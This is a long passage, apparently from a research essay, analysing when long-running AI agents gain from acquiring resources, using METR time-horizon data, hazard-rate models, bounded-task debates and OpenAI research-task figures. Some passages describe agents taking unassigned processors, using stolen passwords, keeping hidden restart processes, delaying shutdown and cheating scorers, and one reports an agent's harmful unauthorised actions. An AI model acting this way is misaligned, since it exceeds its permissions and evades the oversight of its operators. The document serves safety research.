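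Unreliability even makes the investment more valuable. On an eight-hour job, the acquisition cuts the agent's exposure to mistakes to 6.9 hours. That raises the pass rate from 63% to 67% if the half-life is 12 hours, from 35% to 41% if it is 320 minutes, and from 0.4% to 0.8% if it is one hour. A perfect agent would pass either way and gain only an earlier finish. In percentage points, the gain on this job is largest when the half-life is a little over five hours. Agents have the most to learn from tasks somewhat beyond what they can reliably do, so developers who choose such tasks for training are also choosing the ones where saved hours raise the expected reward most.

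The result assumes that an hour spent acquiring resources is no riskier than an hour spent on the job. If an hour spent searching for credentials is twice as likely to ruin the run, the break-even length doubles to five hours. The result also assumes that the acquired resources give the agent fewer chances to fail. Processors that shorten the waiting but leave the same steps to get right would not raise the pass rate, unless the job has a time limit.

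An unreliable agent also has reason to invest in becoming more reliable. Suppose it spends 30 minutes writing tests that halve its hazard rate for the rest of the job. On a pass-or-fail task, this raises its chance of passing whenever the job is longer than one hour. An agent that never made mistakes would gain nothing from the tests. Tests, notes and saved checkpoints are benign accumulation. But a spare copy of the work on a machine that nobody assigned to the agent, or a hidden process that restarts the agent after a crash, lowers the hazard rate in the same way and earns the same reward.

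### How constant the hazard is

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds four times in five, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR figures for the same model of about 20 and 55 minutes, which raise the ratio to 0.36, above the prediction instead of below it.

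Claude Opus 4.6 is much further from a constant hazard. METR puts its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes and its 50% horizon at 12 hours, a ratio of 0.10, whereas a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. The gap was wider in February 2026, when Wikipedia listed 63 minutes and 14.5 hours. METR then fixed a modelling mistake, and the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

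The 80% horizon is uncertain, though. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refitted the data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In the comments, a METR researcher compared the results for what he thought was Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length and 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

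Differences between tasks probably explain much of the departure from a constant hazard. METR runs each agent six times on each task. If every run on tasks near the agent's horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result about 3% of the time. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, each with the success rate for the task's length.

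A mixture like this bends the average curve even if every task has a constant hazard. Suppose the agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 24 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 3.4 hours and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, or 0.20 times as long. The hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer because successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier half.

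Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Hamilton (2026) changed his mind. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard survival model with an extra parameter k. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for the human testers. Hamilton concluded that agents get better as they go rather than accumulating errors.

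That conclusion goes further than the data. Ord himself had warned in a 2025 footnote that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make the hazard appear to decline. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a curve of the kind METR fits, if it falls gently enough, could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards, and that no amount of data with one run per task can tell them apart. Repeated runs can, under some assumptions. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance of passing two one-hour attempts in a row should equal the chance of passing one attempt at a two-hour task. In METR's current data, the median model passes pairs of attempts about as often as single attempts at tasks only 1.6 times as long. This suggests that either the hazard rises during a task or difficulty grows faster than the time people need, and Zhao cannot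 separate the two. The finding also depends on which tasks are included. In the main analysis, the interval excluded a constant hazard for nine of ten leading models, but it did so for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

The dispute matters less than one might expect for the payoff from gathering resources, because an agent that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones at the start, and follows one policy on all of them, gets an expected output that depends only on the average curve, whatever produced it. With a 12-hour median and Ord's typical k of 0.6, the longest acquisition worth making at g = 25% is 9.6 hours, up from 3.9 with a constant hazard. METR's type of curve, fitted to the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, has no ceiling, because its tail is so fat that an unlimited run has an unlimited expected output. Hamilton found that the two curves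 fit the data about equally well. The size of the discount thus depends on success rates at lengths well beyond the 50% horizon, where there are few tasks; only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite have measured human times. These calculations also assume that the first hour of a 12-hour task is like a one-hour task, which nobody has checked on these tasks.

An agent that can recognise an easy task faces almost no discount on it, since it will very probably finish. The unanimous results also limit what the agent can learn from training. When all attempts at a task pass, or all fail, each attempt's reward equals the group's average, so its advantage is zero and the update changes nothing. In pass-or-fail training, the reward can favour an acquisition only on tasks with mixed results, or on tasks the agent would otherwise always fail, where the acquisition makes some attempts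 succeed.

### Errors, recovery and persistence in long runs

Controlled experiments can track errors step by step, which METR's pass-or-fail data can't. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models were almost perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so the hazard rose.

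To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When they inserted wrong answers, all of these models became less accurate, and accuracy fell further the more errors the record contained. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

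A rising hazard weakens the case for early investment, because the agent spends its most reliable hours on preparation and does the actual job in its least reliable ones. Today's agents are reasoning models, and the results for such models suggest that this handicap has shrunk. But keeping a running total is very different from doing a week of research, and the test counted a run as failed after any single error, so it could not show recovery. Attempts to recover can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites evidence that asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and recommends counting these along with the errors the model repairs.

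The survival formulas also assume that a fatal error ends the run, but real agents often carry on after one. Wang and colleagues described an agent that spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and it had failed long before it stopped. An agent that has already failed can keep taking processors or trying passwords with no prospect of a better score. Resource gathering late in an ordinary run may therefore mean that the agent is stuck, so observers who want to know whether gathering improves the score have to check whether the agent was still making progress when it started gathering.

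### Agents that stop when their resources run out

Some failures come from running out of money, computing time or a user's patience. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget. Each reward adds to the budget or subtracts from it, and when the budget reaches zero the agent stops and earns nothing more. Losses beyond the budget do not count against the agent, a property the paper calls limited liability, after the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

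In their example, an assistant's budget is its user's satisfaction, measured in points. A satisfied reply from the user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. Asking the user for more detail always adds 1 point. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20 points, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time but otherwise loses 100 points, for an average gain of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the agent can lose only 10 points in either case, so the moderate answer averages 8 points for the agent and the very detailed one averages 9. The agent therefore chooses the very detailed answer, even though it is worse for the user on average.

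With many rounds left, an agent with the same low budget is cautious, because it would lose all its future rewards if it were forced to stop. It asks for more detail, building up a reserve one point at a time until a single bad reply can no longer end the conversation, and then switches to the moderate answer. In a numerical comparison of run lengths, the agent stops taking the risky action when runs reach somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. The proofs of these tendencies assume an agent that plans perfectly, knows all the probabilities and manages a single resource. The step counts are therefore a poor guide to real agents, but the shift toward caution in longer runs follows from simple incentives.

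Applied to resource gathering, the model implies that longer runs make a reserve more valuable but also make an agent more reluctant to get one by a route that might end the run, such as using a stolen password on a monitored server. An agent close to its deadline with almost no budget left has little to lose by using the same password. Larger penalties would not deter it, because they come out of that budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to raise the reward for a safe alternative instead, which works only if there is an action that cannot lead to the bad outcome.

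## Fixed deliverables and open-ended scores

Working faster raises an agent's score only if the score still depends on speed. Take a fixed deliverable that needs L hours of direct work, with a reward of 1 for finishing by a deadline of D hours and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts work immediately finishes after L hours. An agent that first spends c hours raising its work rate by a fraction g finishes after c + L/(1 + g) hours. The acquisition therefore changes the result only when

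c + L/(1 + g) ≤ D < L.

With L = 10 hours, c = 1 hour and g = 50%, the agent that acquires resources first finishes after 7.7 hours, so the window runs from 7.7 to 10 hours. If the deadline is seven hours, both agents fail, and if it is twelve, both pass. Outside the window, the extra resources don't improve the result, except that a shorter job gives an unreliable agent less time to make a fatal error.

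If the score is the amount of work done, every gain in speed raises it once the run exceeds the break-even length, which is three hours here. The table compares the two kinds of score for the same acquisition.

| Deadline | Ten-hour deliverable, direct | Ten-hour deliverable, acquiring first | Hours' worth of work, direct | Hours' worth of work, acquiring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | fails | fails | 2 | 1.5 |
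| 5 hours | fails | fails | 5 | 6 |
| 9 hours | fails | passes | 9 | 12 |
| 12 hours | passes | passes | 12 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | passes | passes | 24 | 34.5 |

The window of deadlines that the agent can meet only by gathering resources first is Lg/(1 + g) − c hours wide. It exists only for jobs longer than the break-even length of three hours, and it widens with job length, to 2.3 hours for a ten-hour job and 32 hours for a 100-hour one. If the developer always allows at least L hours, the agent never needs the extra resources to finish on time, however long the job is. For jobs shorter than three hours, gathering resources can only do harm. A one-hour job takes 1.7 hours if the agent gathers resources first, so it misses any deadline between 1 and 1.7 hours that it would otherwise have met.

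A real agent rarely knows L in advance. Suppose the deadline is 12 hours and the job is equally likely to need anything from 6 to 14. Direct work finishes in time 75% of the time, while an agent that acquires resources first can do 16.5 hours' worth of work, so it always finishes. With a 14-hour deadline, both always finish. Acquiring first therefore helps only when direct work might overrun, and slack removes that risk. METR limits its agents' tokens and time, then checks whether each model had enough tokens. Similar slack in training would remove most of the reward for gathering resources on fixed deliverables, though agents that get stuck would use up the extra time and computing power.

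However, training on fixed deliverables with generous deadlines does not teach an agent to stop gathering resources, because an update changes nothing when every attempt passes. An agent that learned to gather resources on open-ended tasks would therefore keep doing so on these deliverables.

### Sorting real tasks

| Task | What raises the score | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Make a test suite pass | Nothing, once the last test passes | Fixed deliverable |
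| Port a codebase to another language | Nothing, once the new version behaves like the old one | Fixed deliverable, often a very long one |
| Fix as many bugs as possible in a day | Each further bug | Open-ended, although each bug is a fixed deliverable |
| Set a record on a benchmark | Any improvement, up to the highest possible score | Open-ended with a ceiling |
| Make a profit over a period | Any further profitable sale | Open-ended |

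A small change in scoring can turn a fixed deliverable into an open-ended task. If a test suite gives partial credit for each test passed, the ten-hour job behaves like an open-ended task for any deadline between three and ten hours. With a five-hour deadline, an agent that works directly passes 50% of the tests, and one that acquires resources first passes 60%.

Porting a large codebase is the clearest example of a long job with a definite end. The tool from the earlier table takes four hours to build and speeds up work by 10%, so a 200-hour port would take about 186 hours, including building the tool. Saving 14 hours changes the result only if the deadline is under 200 hours, and building the tool is benign anyway.

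METR says it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. But if one agent has to solve them all in one training episode, it has about a thousand hours to benefit from any resources it gathers. Long episodes can therefore reward resource gathering even when each task in them is short.

The usual goal in research benchmarks is a record score, and additional work brings diminishing returns. Suppose that W hours' worth of work earns a score of 1 − e^(−W/10). The one-hour acquisition raises the score from 63% to 74% in a ten-hour run, but only from 98.2% to 99.7% in a 40-hour run. The break-even length is still three hours, but the benefit shrinks as the score approaches its ceiling. Profit is limited only by the size of the market, which is one reason researchers use simulated businesses to study accumulation.

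### Fixed deliverables with something extra in the reward

Developers often want agents to finish quickly, and rewarding speed removes the deadline window. Suppose a pass earns 1, minus 0.01 for each hour taken. On the ten-hour job, working directly earns 0.90 and acquiring resources first earns 0.923, however late the deadline. Acquiring resources first now earns more on any job longer than three hours.

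A penalty for using computing power can cancel this gain. If the penalty is 0.005 per hour of using the extra processors, the 6.7 hours of faster work reduce the agent's reward by 0.033, to 0.89. But the penalty probably covers only the processors that the owner supplies, so an agent that uses another team's without permission would still earn 0.923. The penalty can therefore discourage the agent from asking for processors while still leaving it an incentive to take them.

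Vague grading also leaves room for more work after the job meets its stated requirements. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks, so work that passes the tests evidently often has room for improvement. Suppose the ten-hour job has a twelve-hour limit and the grader rewards polish. An agent that starts on the job directly has two hours left for polishing. An agent that acquires processors first has 4.3 hours left, in which it does as much as it would have done in 6.5 hours at its original speed. Extra speed then raises the score much as it would on an open-ended job. However, a grader who reads the record of the whole run might notice where the processors came from.

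Even with a strict pass-or-fail test, an agent can keep working on a finished job to raise its chance of passing. Suppose that after ten hours its program has a 95% chance of passing hidden tests, and each two-hour review halves the remaining risk. Five reviews raise the chance to 99.84%, and more reviews would never bring it to 100%. If the deadline is 20 hours and there is no penalty for extra time, the best plan is to keep reviewing until then. The faster agent has time for nine reviews and reaches 99.99%, so the acquisition still helps a little, even though either agent could finish the job with hours to spare.

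### The case for bounded tasks

AI safety researchers have long debated whether limited tasks make for safe agents. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a generally capable system that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that such a system might be safer than one that makes long-term plans and directs its own open-ended operations.

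Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He sees no organising principle in present models that would establish a long-term goal, because developers optimise them to perform tasks and their own survival is not part of the training objective. He accepts that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves. If he is right, a 1,000-hour port is the same kind of task as a 20-minute bug fix, since both have an end.

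The best-known reply is in Soares (2017), *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, which uses the scene from the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The task is bounded, since the broom gets no extra points for extra water. But Soares supposes that the broom runs a program that picks whichever action has the highest expected score. Even if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly surer, so maximising the probability of success makes a bounded task open-ended.

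Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips has the same problem. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of one of his books, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investments less valuable than direct work. Unlike Soares's broom, a training episode usually has a time limit.

### Agents that accept a good-enough result

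One way to avoid endless checking is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any result above some threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considered one whose threshold is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. He argued that if it could rewrite itself, it might meet the threshold by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would be at least as good at making paperclips.

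A commenter on his post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. She knows she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so she expects 8.5 on average. If she were a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect nine on average, so she can meet her target only by becoming one.

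Other commenters replied that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined until someone specifies how it chooses among good-enough options. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover satisficers that choose at random. If most of the good-enough plans involve gathering resources, such an agent will usually gather them, even though it doesn't need to.

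### What a pass-or-fail reward teaches

Training an agent with a pass mark does not make it a satisficer, even though the mark resembles a satisficer's threshold. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward equals the probability of passing, so a policy that maximises it keeps checking its work until the deadline. One of Armstrong's commenters made the same point about satisficers in general. Soares is therefore right about the best possible policy under this reward.

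But training is much less sensitive to small gains than such a policy. The difference between a 95% and a 97.5% pass rate reaches twice its standard error after about 460 attempts of each kind, while the difference between 99.9% and 99.95% takes about 24,000. If a trainer compares attempts in groups of eight and the pass rate is 99.9%, more than 99% of groups contain no failures, so the model learns nothing from those groups. The pressure to gather resources for extra certainty therefore fades as the pass rate approaches 100%, even though nobody designed a stopping point.

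Under a pass-or-fail reward with a generous deadline, the argument for bounded tasks holds fairly well as a claim about what training teaches, but less well for a model that has learned to reason about its chances of passing. Such a model might spend another hour on a 0.1% improvement in those chances, even if training never rewarded one that small. Whether current agents do this is an empirical question.

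Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the behaviour that developers would want. An agent asked to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, without working further for tiny gains in its score. A reward that gave full marks to any plan with at least a 95% chance of success would give the agent no reason to improve a plan beyond that point. But a trainer sees only whether an attempt passed, not how likely it was to pass. The nearest practical equivalent may be to drop a task from training once the agent passes it 95% of the time.

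A time penalty also gives the agent a reason to stop checking its work. At 0.01 per hour, the first two-hour review incurs a penalty of 0.02 and raises the chance of passing by 0.025. A second review incurs the same penalty but adds only 0.0125, so the agent does best to stop after one. But the same penalty also makes the acquisition worthwhile on every job longer than three hours, because the added resources make the agent faster.

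### When the score has no natural end

None of this makes open-ended objectives safe at any length, because an agent that maximises profit or tries to beat a record never completes its task. A bounded job can also contain open-ended parts. Soares points out that a system with a limited overall task may have subprocesses that each maximise something else, such as memory efficiency. Similarly, an agent porting a codebase might ask a second agent to make one component as fast as possible, a goal with no definite end.

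The end of the run is then the main limit, and an agent may be able to delay it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids with a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, the run ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent presses the button. The best available coin is worth 2 in the short run and 3 in the long one, so an agent that only maximised coin value would always press the button.

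Their remedy is to divide the value of the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so that the best short run and the best long run both earn 1. They then reduce the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often in a series of runs. If the reduction factor is 0.9, for example, an agent that has just taken two long runs in a row earns 0.9 for a perfect third one and 1.11 for a perfect short one. The best policy is to choose the length at random and collect as much as possible either way. The agents learned to do this, and they did not need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins effectively.

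Scaling the score in this way removes the gain from extending a run, for example by keeping a server past its allotted time, but not the gain from extra processors, which let an agent collect more in a run of the same length.

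## Measurements: how fast task horizons have grown and what they leave out

The invented acquisitions in the earlier tables break even on tasks lasting between one hour and about two days. METR's task horizons are the best-known evidence on whether agents can finish tasks that long. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human worker 16 hours, so it doesn't show how long an agent would have to gather resources and use them. The tasks also leave an agent very little to gather.

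### From human times to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours, while an ordinary average would give five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality tests.

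Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find runs in which the agent may have cheated the scorer, and rescores them where necessary. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% and 50% horizons given earlier imply that b is about 0.6. That makes a very flat curve, which predicts success on 40% of 24-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

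| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
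| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR added it in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. They predate the March 2026 correction, so the horizons in the most recent rows may be somewhat too long. The rounded figure for GPT-3.5 is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

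The level of these figures depends on which tasks METR includes. In January it replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

### Why 16 hours is the limit

Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on that model's horizon, and METR has been running short of them. A METR staff member, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

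With so few long tasks, chance can change the estimate a lot. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 19 tasks, the share it solved would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Running each task six times helps little, because repeated runs of the same task usually give the same result. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate falls by only about ten points when tasks double in length, so an error of 11 points shifts the horizon by a factor of about two. The human times for most of the long tasks are also guesses. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable.

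### Competing doubling times

METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow depends on where the data begin.

| Data from | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not rerun the oldest models on the new suite, so the first row uses their old figures in both columns. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* summarized the January update more cautiously, as growth of tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power.

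Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models covered most of that easier range between March 2023, with GPT-4, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes some or all of that period.

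The estimated growth rate is still more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times were assumed to be off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

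Whether agents can finish tasks longer than a given break-even length depends on the level of their task horizon, which is less certain than its growth rate. But with a doubling time of 110 days, a 2.3-fold error in the level changes the date at which agents reach a given length by only about four and a half months.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks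 that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, the METR staff member's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. The 3.6-month doubling time is longer than the 89 days in the January analysis, but the tasks are different, so the comparison does not show that progress has slowed.

A work week here means about 40 hours of human effort. The week-long research task in the opening example ran continuously for 168 hours. A 40-hour horizon would take about six months to reach 168 hours if it doubled every 89 days, and more than thirteen months if it doubled every 196 days.

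The update also found weaknesses in models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for resource gathering because an agent needs judgement to decide whether two hours of preparation will be worthwhile, and one with poor judgement may prepare too much, too little or for the wrong thing.

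### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever tasks their work requires, often in the company's own research systems, so these tasks are messier than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures success on them. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

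The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by kind of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

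If the hazard rate were constant, a 46% success rate would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. Agents may become more reliable as they go, but researchers also likely delegate only the long tasks that suit an agent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise since March therefore reflects both better agents and a different selection of tasks.

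These figures are much lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Definitions explain part of this gap, because METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that someone who knows the field well might be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

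OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to ordinary work, but METR's may be closer for training, because outcome-based reinforcement learning also needs tasks whose success a program can check. Such training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Many of the open-ended projects where early investment would help most are like this, so they will be harder to train on even once agents can do them.

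In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Each intervention gives someone a chance to notice what the agent has gathered or to give it what it needs.

### Human hours and an agent's opportunities

METR attributes agents' speed largely to their taking fewer actions than people. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. They also type faster, but a computation takes them as long as it takes a person on the same processors. In the earlier example, a person's ten-hour job includes four hours of waiting for computations, and doubling the processors makes the work 25% faster. An agent that thinks and types five times as fast needs 5.2 hours for the same job. Doubling the processors cuts that to 3.2 hours, which makes the work 62.5% faster. If the processors take 30 minutes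 to get, the break-even length is 2.5 hours for the person and 1.3 hours for the agent.

Whether a tool saves time, by contrast, depends on how often the worker uses it, however fast the worker is. If writing a script takes as long as 15 uses save, the worker has to use it more than 15 times. A person who debugs a program in 40 attempts would save time by writing the script, but an agent that needs five attempts would not. A 16-hour horizon measured in human time could therefore overstate an agent's reason to build tools and understate its reason to get processors.

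METR's tasks also contain little worth gathering. They are self-contained, with clear success criteria, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and existing systems. METR checks that each model had enough tokens, so extra tokens would probably add little to the score. Its reviewers also look for runs that beat the scorer by cheating, so breaking the rules might not improve the published figure. A long horizon is therefore evidence that a model can do hard work with the resources METR provides, but not evidence about what it would do if more were within reach.

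The suite also excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves, where extra computing power helps most. If agents can do a share s of a job in parallel, n agents finish it in (1 − s) + s/n of the time one agent would take. For debugging a single failing test, s is close to zero, and ten agents are barely faster than one. If s is 90%, ten agents finish in 19% of the time. Even if getting the other nine agents took an hour, it would save time on any job that would take one agent longer than about an hour and a quarter.

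A METR staff member argues in Planned Obsolescence that few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long, and that most large software projects are closer to a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. The author doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

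A colleague of the author's proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would. That may be a better measure of difficulty, but it would hide how much of the work extra resources could speed up. A project that takes one person 2,000 hours and a large team 100 would count as 100 hours, though it still contains 2,000 hours of such work.

People also build tools and gather resources during tasks, so METR's human times already include some accumulation. Consider a job that would take ten hours of direct work. If the tester spends the first hour building a tool that speeds up the rest by 25%, METR records nine hours. An agent that never builds tools has to do ten hours of direct work to pass this nine-hour task, while one that does build them may pass partly because of them. The horizon doesn't distinguish between these two agents. Records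 of how testers spent their time could be more useful here than the totals. If testers rarely built tools on two-hour tasks and usually did on ten-hour ones, that would be a direct measurement of the task length at which benign accumulation starts to save people time.

### Measures closer to the question

Step counts show whether a run was long enough for an early investment to help, but not whether the agent made one. Wang and colleagues report that the agent that renamed its account and then waited for a reply took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, the renaming and a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage. Counting such changes, with those the task's owner had authorised separated from the rest, would come much closer to measuring acquisitive behaviour than any measure of length.

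Spending is easy to record and has risen steeply. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computation a day in mid-August, and OpenAI put the figure for October at $2,400. Agents' total running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. These totals don't show how long each run lasted, since 5.7 such days, or about 46 hours, could be four agents running for more than 11 hours each or some 270 ten-minute jobs. Spending data would be more useful if developers broke it down by run and by stage, because an agent that invests early should spend a good deal before making any progress on the deliverable.

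The most useful quantity to measure would be the value of a little more of each resource. OpenAI's experience suggests that researchers rarely run out of uses for computing power. When the company tightened security around Astra in August, its allocation of processors to Astra-class work in the training research it analysed fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Researchers could estimate the value of extra resources to agents by running the same tasks with the normal allowance and with twice as much.

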